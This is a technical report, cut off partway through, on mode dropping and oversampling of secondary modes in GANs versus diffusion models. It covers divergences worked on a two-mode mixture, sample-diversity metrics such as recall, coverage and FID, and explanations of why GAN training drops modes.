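# Mode collapse and oversampling of secondary modes in GANs, and whether denoising diffusion training avoids them

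## GANs, diffusion models and the two ways of misrepresenting the data

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, and produces new examples of the same kind. People usually judge such a model by how convincing each sample looks. It should also produce each kind of example about as often as the collection contains it, a requirement that is easier to overlook. If a fifth of the training photographs show cats, about a fifth of the generated ones should too. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became known both for sharp pictures and for failing to match these proportions. Diffusion models, a later family, learn quite differently, and this directly affects which kinds of example a model leaves out or produces too often.

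### The adversarial game

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, typically from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and turns it into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. The two networks pull a single quantity V in opposite directions:

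$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \underset{\text{real } x}{\mathbb{E}}\,\log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random } z}{\mathbb{E}}\,\log\bigl(1-D(G(z))\bigr)$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average, over real examples in the first term and over random vectors in the second. V is high when D gives real examples scores near 1 and generated ones scores near 0. Training alternates between updates to D that raise V and updates to G that lower it. G affects only the second term, so it learns about the training data only through D's scores.

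Goodfellow and colleagues analyzed this game under ideal conditions. For a fixed generator whose samples have density p_g, the best discriminator is D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, a measure of how much they differ. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. However, the proof assumes that G and D can be any functions, so its guarantee doesn't extend to real networks, which have a limited form and learn by small adjustments to their parameters.

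Practitioners also rarely train the generator on V itself. Early in training the samples are poor, the discriminator rejects them with confidence, and log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat, which leaves the generator almost no gradient to follow. The 2014 paper already contained the remedy, which is to have the generator minimise a different loss:

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]$$

The non-saturating loss gives the generator a much larger gradient than the original loss when the discriminator D confidently rejects a sample. Most discriminators compute a raw score and convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. For a generated sample that D scores at 0.01, the slope with respect to the raw score has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the non-saturating loss. Both push in the same direction. According to *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative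 adversarial networks* (2020), the field has largely ignored the original loss because it saturates, which makes training break down. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes the non-saturating loss as a heuristic motivated only by keeping gradients strong. Once the generator uses it, the Jensen-Shannon result no longer describes what the generator minimises.

Diffusion models have no discriminator. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that they could produce high-quality images. In that paper's version, a fixed procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to a training example 1,000 times, until almost nothing but noise remains. A formula gives the noisy version at any step directly, as a weighted sum of the original example and a single sample of noise. Training picks an example, a step and a noise sample at random, and adjusts one network to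 predict the noise from the noisy version, with squared error as the loss. Every training example therefore enters the loss directly. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps, each time removing part of the noise that the network predicts and adding a small amount of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail, and notes that the many steps make sampling slower than with a generator that works in a single pass.

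### Modes, and what can happen to them

A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as one digit in a set of handwritten numerals, one object class in a set of photographs, or one peak of a mathematical mixture. Its mixture weight is the share of the data, or of a model's samples, that falls in it. A secondary mode holds less of the data than the largest mode.

Mode dropping means that the model produces nothing, or almost nothing, from a mode in the data. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which all the samples come from one or a few modes or are near copies of each other. Oversampling means that the model produces a mode more often than it occurs in the data. (In statistics, "oversampling" also means repeating rare examples in a training set.) Since the modes' shares of the model's output add up to one, oversampling one mode means undersampling something else, and dropping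 a small mode increases the share of the others. In the case of an oversampled secondary mode, the model produces a minority kind of example far too often at the expense of the majority.

Writers on GANs often use "mode collapse" broadly, but the first account of it was narrow. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it may map too many values of z to the same output for its samples to match the diversity of the data. They called this "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's tutorial also described several inputs mapping to one output, but distinguished complete collapse, which is rare in practice, from partial collapse, which is common. In partial collapse, a batch of images may share colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles.

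Later definitions shifted from the generator's mapping to its samples. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) includes both, describing a generator that produces a limited range of samples by mapping different inputs to one point. *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* uses a broader definition, counting any failure to capture "every aspect of diversity present in the real data distribution". Under that wording, a model that generates every mode but in the wrong proportions might also qualify.

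*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) separates two meanings of "mode collapse". A model that trains on animal pictures and never generates a lizard has lost a mode, while a model that turns two distant vectors z into the same picture of a lizard has a redundant mapping. Either can happen without the other. For example, a generator might send thousands of different vectors to nearly the same "7" and still produce all ten digits in the right proportions. The paper defines mode collapse using only the data distribution P and the generator's distribution Q, without considering the mapping. The pair shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse, for some ε smaller than δ, if P gives some set of possible samples probability at least δ and Q gives the same set probability at most ε. The collapse is severe when ε is small and δ is much larger. Exchanging P and Q gives the definition of the opposite fault, mode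 augmentation, which corresponds to oversampling. The paper adds that the literature loosely uses "mode collapse" for both faults.

The definition does not require drawing a boundary around each mode, which is very hard for images. But almost any error satisfies it for some pair of numbers, so anyone who uses the label has to state the numbers too.

### A mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2

To compare the two failures, suppose the data form two well-separated modes, a large one with weight 0.8 and a secondary one with weight 0.2. Model A drops the secondary mode, so its weights are 1 and 0. Model B oversamples it, with weights 0.5 and 0.5. Assume that both models reproduce the shape of every mode they generate exactly and err only in the proportions. Because the modes do not overlap, every comparison between data and model then depends only on the weights. In the terms of Lin and colleagues,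 model A shows (0, 0.2)-mode collapse and model B shows (0.2, 0.5)-mode augmentation.

The standard measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over a list of modes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and the order of the two matters. Forward KL puts the data first, KL(data||model), and averages over what the data contain. Reverse KL, KL(model||data), averages over what the model produces. The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two symmetrically: it takes the midpoint M of the two distributions and averages KL(data||M) and KL(model||M).

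| Measure | Model A: weights (1, 0) | Model B: weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.193 |
| Reverse KL | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.075 | 0.051 |
| Reverse KL minus twice Jensen-Shannon | 0.073 | 0.122 |

For model B the forward KL is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or 0.193 nats. For model A the second term is 0.2 ln(0.2/0), so the forward KL is infinite. In practice, a model seldom gives a mode a weight of exactly zero. If model A gave the secondary mode a weight of one in a million, its forward KL would be about 2.26 nats, more than ten times model B's, and each further tenfold cut in that weight would add 0.46. Maximum-likelihood training also minimises forward KL, and the loss in diffusion training derives from a bound on the same quantity.

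Reverse KL is the same for both models. It is 1 × ln(1/0.8) for model A and 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) for model B, and both equal ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats. The mode that model A never generates contributes nothing to its sum, so its divergence comes entirely from giving the large mode weight 1 instead of 0.8. The two values are equal because the secondary mode has weight 0.2. If that weight were 0.1, reverse KL would be 0.105 nats for a model that dropped the mode and 0.511 for one that split its samples evenly. Dropping a mode increases reverse KL less when the mode is rarer.

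Like forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence favors model B, but only slightly. Model A's midpoint with the data is (0.9, 0.1), and the two KL terms are 0.044 and 0.105, which average to 0.075. Model B's midpoint is (0.65, 0.35), with terms of 0.054 and 0.047 and an average of 0.051. The midpoint has some weight wherever either distribution does, so neither KL term can be infinite. Even for two distributions with no overlap, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

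The last row of the table is closest to GANs as people train them. Arjovsky and Bottou proved, in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), that with an ideal discriminator a gradient step on the non-saturating loss moves the generator down the gradient of reverse KL minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They attributed mode dropping to the reverse KL term, which penalizes fake-looking samples heavily and missing modes very little. In the example, the Jensen-Shannon term is what favors mode dropping, although they expected it not to affect this pattern because it is symmetric. Reverse KL is the same for both models, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is larger for model A, which drops the mode. Subtracting it therefore leaves model A with the lower value, 0.073, compared with 0.122 for model B, which oversamples the mode.

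Which failure a training objective penalises more therefore depends on the choice of divergence, and reasonable choices give different answers. Lin and colleagues analysed GANs with another divergence, total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. It is 0.2 for model A and 0.3 for model B, so oversampling is again the worse fault. Total variation can also be the same for a generator that misses part of the data and one that covers all of it. Lin and colleagues compared two generators for data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first never produced anything below 0.2. The second covered the whole range, with density 0.6 in the lower half and 1.4 in the upper half. The total variation from the data is exactly 0.2 for both.

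All of these measures reach their minimum, zero, only at the true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a model that reached those weights would commit neither error. The ranking matters when something prevents the model from reaching them. The standard example is a model too simple for the data, which Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. Minimizing forward KL spreads the Gaussian across both peaks, which also puts samples in the empty gap between them. Minimizing reverse KL places it on either one of the peaks and ignores the other. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) repeats the exercise and gets the same result.

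Arjovsky and Bottou argued roughly that GANs drop modes because they minimise the wrong divergence, but Goodfellow concluded that the training procedure is probably at fault. GANs whose generator loss approximates forward KL still produce only a small number of modes, although minimising forward KL should prevent this. Minimising reverse KL favours as many modes as the model has the capacity to represent, and GANs often produce far fewer.

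## How dropped and oversampled modes are measured

The divergences for models A and B were easy to calculate because the example fixed the weight of each mode. Photographs have no such list of modes and weights, and a GAN produces samples without giving their probabilities. Researchers therefore draw thousands of samples and compare them with real examples. Some tests count the samples in each mode, while others measure distances between images.

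### Counting labelled modes

StackedMNIST is a test set with 1,000 known modes. Each image stacks three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in its red, green and blue channels, and all 1,000 digit combinations are equally common. To test a generator, researchers run a digit classifier on each channel of its samples and count how often each combination appears. They report the number of combinations that appear at least once and the reverse KL divergence between the generated and true frequencies.

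The count detects only dropped modes. A generator that produces 500 combinations equally often has a count of 500 and a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. A generator that produces all 1,000, but draws half its samples from 100 of them, has a count of 1,000 and a KL divergence of 0.51. Both numbers also depend on how many samples the researchers draw. With 5,000 samples, even a perfect generator would miss about seven combinations by chance. With 25,000, it would almost never miss one, although its KL divergence would still be about 0.02.

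A classifier can reveal missing modes, but Lin and colleagues point out that it can't reveal a loss of variety within a mode. They consider training a new classifier on the generated images more informative, because images with little variety should produce a weaker classifier. StackedMNIST can show that a GAN favours some modes, but not that it favours rare modes over common ones, because its modes all have the same weight.

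### Comparing shares bin by bin

In *On GANs and GMMs*, Richardson and Weiss (2018) proposed a test that needs no labels. It starts by sorting the training images into K bins with K-means, an algorithm that finds K centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. The distances are between raw pixel values. Each generated image then goes into the bin with the nearest centre. If the generator has learned the data distribution, every bin should hold the same share of both sets, apart from sampling noise. A standard two-sample test checks this for each bin:

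$$z = \frac{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{gen}}}{\sqrt{P(1-P)\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{real}}}+\frac{1}{N_{\text{gen}}}\right)}}$$

Here p_real and p_gen are the bin's shares of the real and generated sets, N_real and N_gen are the sizes of those sets, and P is the bin's share of the pooled set.

Suppose a bin holds 20% of 1,000 real images and 30% of 1,000 generated ones. The pooled share is 25%, and the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.002), or 0.0194, so the gap of 0.10 is about 5.2 standard errors. Richardson and Weiss use a 5% significance level, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so this bin counts as different. With only 100 images in each set, the same percentages would differ by 1.6 standard errors, and the bin would not count as different.

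The final score is the number of differing bins divided by K. A perfect generator should score about 0.05, purely by chance. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, real photographs from the held-out test set scored 0.12 with 100 bins, against 0.42 or more for every GAN. The test works in both directions: the examples from one GAN include overfilled and underfilled bins, and many of the bins correspond to visible features such as sunglasses, hats or pose. In a demonstration published with their code, Richardson and Weiss removed every 9 from a held-out set of MNIST digits. Eleven bins then differed, including all those that correspond to a 9. None differed for a random split of the same data. (The demonstration used a stricter threshold of three standard errors.)

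The score counts the bins that differ but does not measure the size of each difference or the quality of the images. With 20,000 images in each set, a bin whose share goes from 20% to 21% counts the same as one whose share goes from 20% to zero. A simple Gaussian mixture model got the best score on CelebA, although its faces were less sharp than those of the GANs. Because only the shares matter, a generator could pass by repeating one image per bin in the right proportions.

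### Looking for duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests for that kind of repetition using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, and in general duplicates become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of equally likely outcomes. Arora and Zhang draw a batch of s images, use a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. They repeat this with new batches, and if about half contain a duplicate, they estimate that the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs.

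Arora and Zhang tried this on GANs trained on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates. That suggests it produces fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. A mixture of three such GANs did no better. Adversarially Learned Inference, a GAN variant that also learns to map images back to random vectors, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. Arora and Zhang considered even this much too low for human faces. The closest training photographs did not match the duplicates, so the GANs were not just copying the training set.

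The s² estimate assumes that the outputs are about equally likely. If a generator has an enormous range of outputs but produces one image 10% of the time, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice, and the estimate would be only a few hundred distinct outputs. A low estimate can therefore mean either few outputs or a few heavily oversampled ones. Arora and Zhang also tested a GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They needed batches of 500 to find duplicate aeroplanes but only 50 to find duplicate cars. Either the GAN could produce no more than about 2,500 distinct cars or it produced some of them far too often, and Arora and Zhang count both as failures.

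The test never compares the samples with the data, so a generator that omitted half of the modes could pass if the other half were varied enough. Richardson and Weiss criticised it for this. The test also requires sharp images, and it was inconclusive for variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model, because the faces they generated were too blurry to compare.

A more recent method, from *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), matches each generated image to the most similar training image and counts how many training images get at least one match. It then estimates, from a fairly small sample, the share that would be matched if sampling continued forever. None of the state-of-the-art models tested exceeded 77% of the training data's diversity. Each training image counts only once, however many generated images match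 it, so the result doesn't show which kinds of image a model overproduces.

### Recall and coverage

Recall is the most common measure of whether a model has missed part of the real data. A pretrained network first converts every real and generated image into a feature vector. A ball around each generated image's vector extends to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, often with k = 3. Recall is the share of real images whose vectors lie inside at least one ball.

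Recall counts a real image as covered if it lies in the ball around at least one generated sample, so it is insensitive to proportions. Suppose a secondary mode contains 2,000 of 10,000 real images. A generator that puts 5,000 of its 10,000 samples there covers the mode, but one that puts only 50 there may also cover it if they are spread out. Each ball extends to the sample's third-nearest neighbour, so the balls are larger when there are fewer samples. Recall can be close to 1 in both cases, although the first generator produces the mode at 2.5 times its true rate and the second at a fortieth of it.

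The growth of the balls can make recall move in the wrong direction. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of evaluation for radiology images, tested this by removing up to 80% of a generated set, one part at a time. As the set shrank, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 with features from one layer of the network, and tended to rise with features from all twelve layers.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) had already proposed an alternative, called coverage, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Coverage draws the balls around the real images instead and reports the share of them that contain at least one generated image. The generator no longer affects the size of the balls, so a stray generated image can't create a huge one. In the radiology experiment, coverage fell as it should with features from every layer.

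Coverage responds to proportions, but weakly. Suppose the real and generated sets are the same size and the generator produces a mode r times as often as the data does. The ball around a real image in that mode contains no generated image only if the k nearest neighbours, counting both real and generated images, are all real. Each is real with probability 1/(1 + r), so the image is covered with probability 1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect model has a coverage of 0.97. Model A from the earlier example, which drops the secondary mode, gets 0.79, while Model B, which produces it 2.5 times as often as the data does, gets 0.93. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) explain the general weakness in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*: a few generated images can lie inside many real balls at once, and adding more may not change the score.

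### FID and other single distances

FID, the most widely used score for image generators, also starts from features. They come from Inception-v3, a network that had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of the real (r) and generated (g) images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

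With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 0 for every image in the large mode and 1 for every image in the secondary mode. The data then have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For model B both are 0.5, so its FID is 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10. A model with exactly the right mode proportions, but with a flaw in every image that shifts the feature by 0.32, also has an FID of 0.10, so the score can't be used to tell wrong proportions from flawed images.

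A model can miss a rare mode and still be a very small distance from the data. In *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019) take data that form three Gaussian peaks, with 90% in the middle and 5% on each side, and fit a single Gaussian to the middle. The total variation distance is at most 0.1 and the reverse KL at most 0.16, but only about one in a billion of the model's samples comes from the side peaks, when one in ten should. Forward KL would be about 4.6 nats if the model were exactly the middle peak, but computing it requires the model's density, which a GAN does not provide.

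Zhong and colleagues suggest replacing the overall distance with a requirement that the model's density be at least some fraction ψ of the data's density at every point. Model A has ψ = 0 because it never generates the secondary mode. Model B has ψ = 0.625, set by the large mode, which it generates at 0.5 instead of 0.8. A model that meets the requirement has a total variation distance of at most 1 − ψ from the data. The fraction ψ directly measures the worst undersampling, but it limits oversampling only through this bound.

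### Metrics against human judges

FID also depends on which image features the Inception network has learned to detect. To see how much this matters, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared metrics with human judgments in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ (portraits) or LSUN-Bedroom. Over 1,000 paid participants then gave 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. A model counted as more realistic the more often participants misjudged its images.

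Diffusion models fooled people most often on every data set except FFHQ, where they were level with GANs. But FID often ranked GANs higher. Except on CIFAR-10, the researchers found no strong correlation between human judgments and any common metric based on Inception features. Maps of the image regions that influenced FID suggested a reason, since these regions were mostly outside the face in portraits and tended to be a single object in bedrooms. When the researchers replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the resulting distances agreed much better with human judgments.

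Another possible explanation was that the diffusion models' images were more realistic but less varied, which would have justified their worse FID scores. To check, Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class. One GAN, GigaGAN, was further from the variety of the training data than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID. Differences in variety therefore didn't explain the ranking.

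The study is strong evidence that FID comparisons of GANs and diffusion models are biased. But its participants judged only realism, so a metric's agreement with them doesn't prove that it detects missing modes. Stein and colleagues found that the DINOv2 distance gives more weight to realism than to variety. A diffusion model with strong guidance, which pushes samples harder towards their label, scored very well despite having clearly less variety within classes.

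### Checking the metrics, and newer ones

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six metrics of realism and six of diversity, including recall and coverage, on artificial data where it is clear how a metric should behave. In one check, the data have ten Gaussian modes and the generator produces nine of them less and less often until only one remains. Coverage passed this check and recall failed, but both passed when the modes disappeared one at a time. All six diversity metrics failed another check, in which the generator replaces two separate modes with one wide Gaussian.

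Every metric failed many of the checks. Räisä and colleagues concluded that none could show whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another model. They defended testing on simple artificial distributions instead of real images by arguing that a metric that fails on simple cases is unlikely to work on complicated ones. Artificial data are also hard to avoid when measuring proportions, because the true mode weights of real photographs are rarely known.

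Salvy and colleagues designed *Clipped Coverage* in response. For each real image, it counts the generated images in the ball, divides by k and caps the result at 1. A final correction makes the average fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. The metric passed the checks with gradually shrinking modes and with the wide Gaussian, but failed several others, including one where the real and generated data differ in only one of many dimensions. Losing variety also doesn't always lower the score. For a GAN trained on bedrooms, moderately restricting the random inputs raised it, because common kinds of bedroom became better covered. Only a stronger restriction lowered it.

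The cap also means that surplus samples in an oversampled mode have an effect only through the shortage they cause elsewhere. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) avoids this by estimating, at each point, the data's density divided by the average of the data's and the model's densities. This ratio lies between 0 and 2, and is near 2 where the model misses part of the data and near 0 where it generates samples that the data lack. For model B, the ratio would be 1.23 in the large mode and 0.57 in the oversampled one.

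*CADMA* (2026) scores shortage and surplus separately. Like coverage, it draws balls around the real images, but it then matches real and generated images one to one. A generated image can be matched only with a real image whose ball contains it, and the method finds the largest possible number of pairs. The matched share replaces coverage. Unmatched real images with a generated image in their ball indicate a shortage. Unmatched generated images inside real balls indicate a surplus, which the paper calls "mode collapse" and which corresponds to oversampling in this report.

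The table applies the method to the mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Only the coverage row accounts for sampling noise, using the formula above.

| Score | Correct weights | Model A: (1, 0) | Model B: (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Coverage, k = 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Matched share | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Shortage | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Surplus | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Model B scores higher than model A on recall and coverage but lower on matched share, which in this example equals one minus the total variation distance. Model A's shortage score is zero because that score excludes real images with no generated image nearby, so a completely dropped mode appears only as a lower matched share.

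In controlled tests on Gaussian mixtures and CIFAR-10, where the correct value was known, the matched share had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for *Clipped Coverage* and about 0.21 for both recall and ordinary coverage. The method can also identify individual images. It showed that StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, generated too many red cars and no old-style aircraft or roosters when trained on CIFAR-10. Its results depend on the feature network, the choice of k and the use of equal numbers of real and generated images.

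## Why GANs drop modes

In the ideal game, the generator ends up reproducing the data distribution exactly, so no mode is lost. Real training departs from that game in several ways. The two networks take small steps in turn, the generator usually minimizes the non-saturating loss, and the generator must be a continuous function. The discriminator has a limited number of parameters, and both networks learn from random batches. Researchers have blamed each of these departures for mode dropping, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

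### The generator's best reply

Suppose the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains. Only the second term of V, the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), depends on the generator, and it is lowest when every sample lands where D is highest. The generator therefore does best by mapping every z to the same top-scoring sample, or to one of several that share the top score. Several papers had stated this without proof before Barnett proved it for any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space. The same strategy is optimal under the non-saturating loss, because that loss also falls as D(G(z)) rises.

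Goodfellow compared the generator's training to learning from rewards. The reward for each z depends only on the discriminator's score for that z's output, not on what the generator does with any other z, so the loss does not reward variety. If the samples crowd onto one point, nothing corrects this until the discriminator lowers its score there and the generator's gradient changes.

The order of optimisation therefore matters. In the game as Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it, min over G of max over D, the discriminator is optimised against a fixed generator. A generator that puts all its output on one point does badly, since the best discriminator gives that point a score near zero. In the reverse order, max over D of min over G, the generator is optimised against a fixed discriminator and can do so by producing a single point. Barnett gives an example of how weakly this reversed game constrains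 the generator. If D outputs ½ everywhere, V equals −log 4, the same value as in the ideal solution, even if the generator produces only one image. Goodfellow attributed mode collapse to alternating gradient steps, which favour neither order, so training can behave like the reversed game.

If each network always makes its best reply to the other, a generator trained on the mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2 can cycle between the modes. When all its samples are in the large mode, the best discriminator scores that mode 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the empty secondary mode 1, so the generator moves all its samples to the secondary mode. The best discriminator then scores the secondary mode 0.2/1.2, or 0.17, and the large mode 1, so the generator moves them all back. Both scores equal ½ only when the generator has the correct weights, and against that discriminator any other split would give the generator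 the same loss.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed this kind of cycling on data made of eight small Gaussians arranged in a ring. A standard GAN put nearly all its samples on one Gaussian at a time, moved around the ring as the discriminator adapted, and never settled. A GAN that generated MNIST digits one column at a time also cycled through digit-like blobs. They describe each generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point, and compare the result to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating gradient steps of a fixed size are known not to converge.

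*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* changed the generator's gradient to account for the discriminator's next ten updates, and the samples then spread over all eight Gaussians. The data and objective were the same, so this is good evidence that the generator had been cycling between modes because it responded only to the current discriminator. It doesn't show that every GAN will cycle. In the same paper, GANs of reasonable size produced all 1,000 modes of StackedMNIST without any change to training, and the networks had to be made smaller to study mode dropping.

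Training the discriminator almost to its optimum before every generator step would restore the intended order of moves, but Arjovsky and Bottou showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* why this is difficult. A generator with fewer random inputs than an image has pixels can only produce images on a thin surface within the space of all images, and real photographs probably lie on thin surfaces too. Two such surfaces barely intersect, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly while its output stays constant around almost every sample, which leaves the generator with no gradient.

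They tested this by training a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator and training a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in under 50 updates. The gradient of the original generator loss shrank quickly, by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 updates in the best case. With the non-saturating loss, the gradients instead grew and became noisier, and following them made the samples visibly worse. Practitioners therefore stop training the discriminator well before it is optimal, which allows the partial collapses that Metz and colleagues describe.

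### The loss that the generator follows

Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation of mode dropping starts from the best discriminator D*, for which D*/(1 − D*) equals the data's density divided by the generator's. The reverse KL divergence of the current generator is then the average of −log D* + log(1 − D*) over its samples. Now hold D* fixed and take a small step in the generator's parameters. The generator's own density also changes, but this adds nothing to the gradient at the starting point. The average of log(1 − D*) has the gradient of twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a result already in the 2014 paper. Moving that term to the other side gives

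$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z[-\log D^*(G(z))] = \nabla\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\|\text{data}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}\right]$$

The left side is the gradient of the non-saturating loss. Arjovsky and Bottou thought the minus sign looked like a fault, because it pushes the two distributions apart. But the whole expression is still a sensible measure of difference. If p is the data distribution, q the model's and m their midpoint, the logarithms combine to give

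$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - 2\,\mathrm{JS} = 2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\|p)$$

which is zero only when the model matches the data. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, arrived at KL(m‖p) by a different route and named it the softened reverse KL. They also trained a GAN small enough to follow its generator's parameters directly. With the original loss it settled at a minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and with the non-saturating loss at a minimum of the softened reverse KL.

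On the 0.8/0.2 mixture, the loss is therefore lower for model A, which drops the secondary mode (0.073), than for model B, which oversamples it (0.122). The two losses would be equal if model B gave the secondary mode about 43% of its samples instead of 50%. For rarer modes, the penalty for dropping a mode is close to zero. Dropping a mode with 1% of the data adds 0.003 nats, compared with 0.010 under plain reverse KL, because the midpoint m still contains half of the missing mode's probability.

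Shannon and colleagues reached the same conclusion for extreme mismatches in general. The softened divergence grows as fast as reverse KL where the model puts samples and the data have none, but more slowly where the model misses data. They think this explains why GANs with the non-saturating loss produce good samples with little variety.

There are two reasons to doubt that the loss is the main cause. First, the identity assumes the best possible discriminator and distributions with overlapping densities, but Arjovsky and Bottou themselves argued that the distributions in GANs usually lack this overlap. For two thin surfaces that barely intersect, reverse KL is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, however close together the surfaces are. Second, the expression is smallest at the correct mode weights, so it can favour dropping modes only if something else keeps the generator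 from reaching those weights.

The calculation by Shannon and colleagues weakens Goodfellow's evidence that GANs trained on forward KL still produce few modes. Goodfellow's example came from f-GAN, a framework for training GANs on many divergences. Its inventors also suggested a non-saturating version of the generator loss, and Shannon and colleagues showed that the non-saturating version of forward KL follows reverse KL. If the models in the example used that version, they were not minimising forward KL. Goodfellow's other objection, that GANs often cover fewer modes than reverse KL would favour, doesn't depend on this example.

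### A continuous function and separate modes

A generator is a continuous function of z, and z comes from a single Gaussian cloud. To produce two well-separated modes, it has to send neighbouring values of z to opposite sides of the gap between them, so it has to be very steep somewhere. Its Lipschitz constant, Lip(g), measures this. It is the steepest slope of the function, or the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how large it has to be. Suppose the data are a mixture of two Gaussians with weights λ and 1 − λ, the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and centres a distance d apart. Any generator that reproduces this mixture exactly must satisfy

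$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \ge \sigma \exp\left[\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda))^2}{2}\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹(λ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share λ of the probability below it.

The proof concerns the probability near a flat surface halfway between the two modes. Let a be the share of the data on one side. The values of z that the generator sends to that side form a region with probability a under the input Gaussian. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability along the edge of any such region is at least φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) per unit of thickness, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

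A generator with steepest slope L can stretch a thin layer of inputs along this edge by at most a factor of L, so its samples near the halfway surface must have a density of at least φ(Φ⁻¹(a))/L. The mixture's density there is only exp(−d²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)). An exact generator must match that density, and solving for L gives the bound with a in place of λ. Each Gaussian spills slightly over the surface, so a is a little closer to ½ than λ is, and replacing a with λ only weakens the bound.

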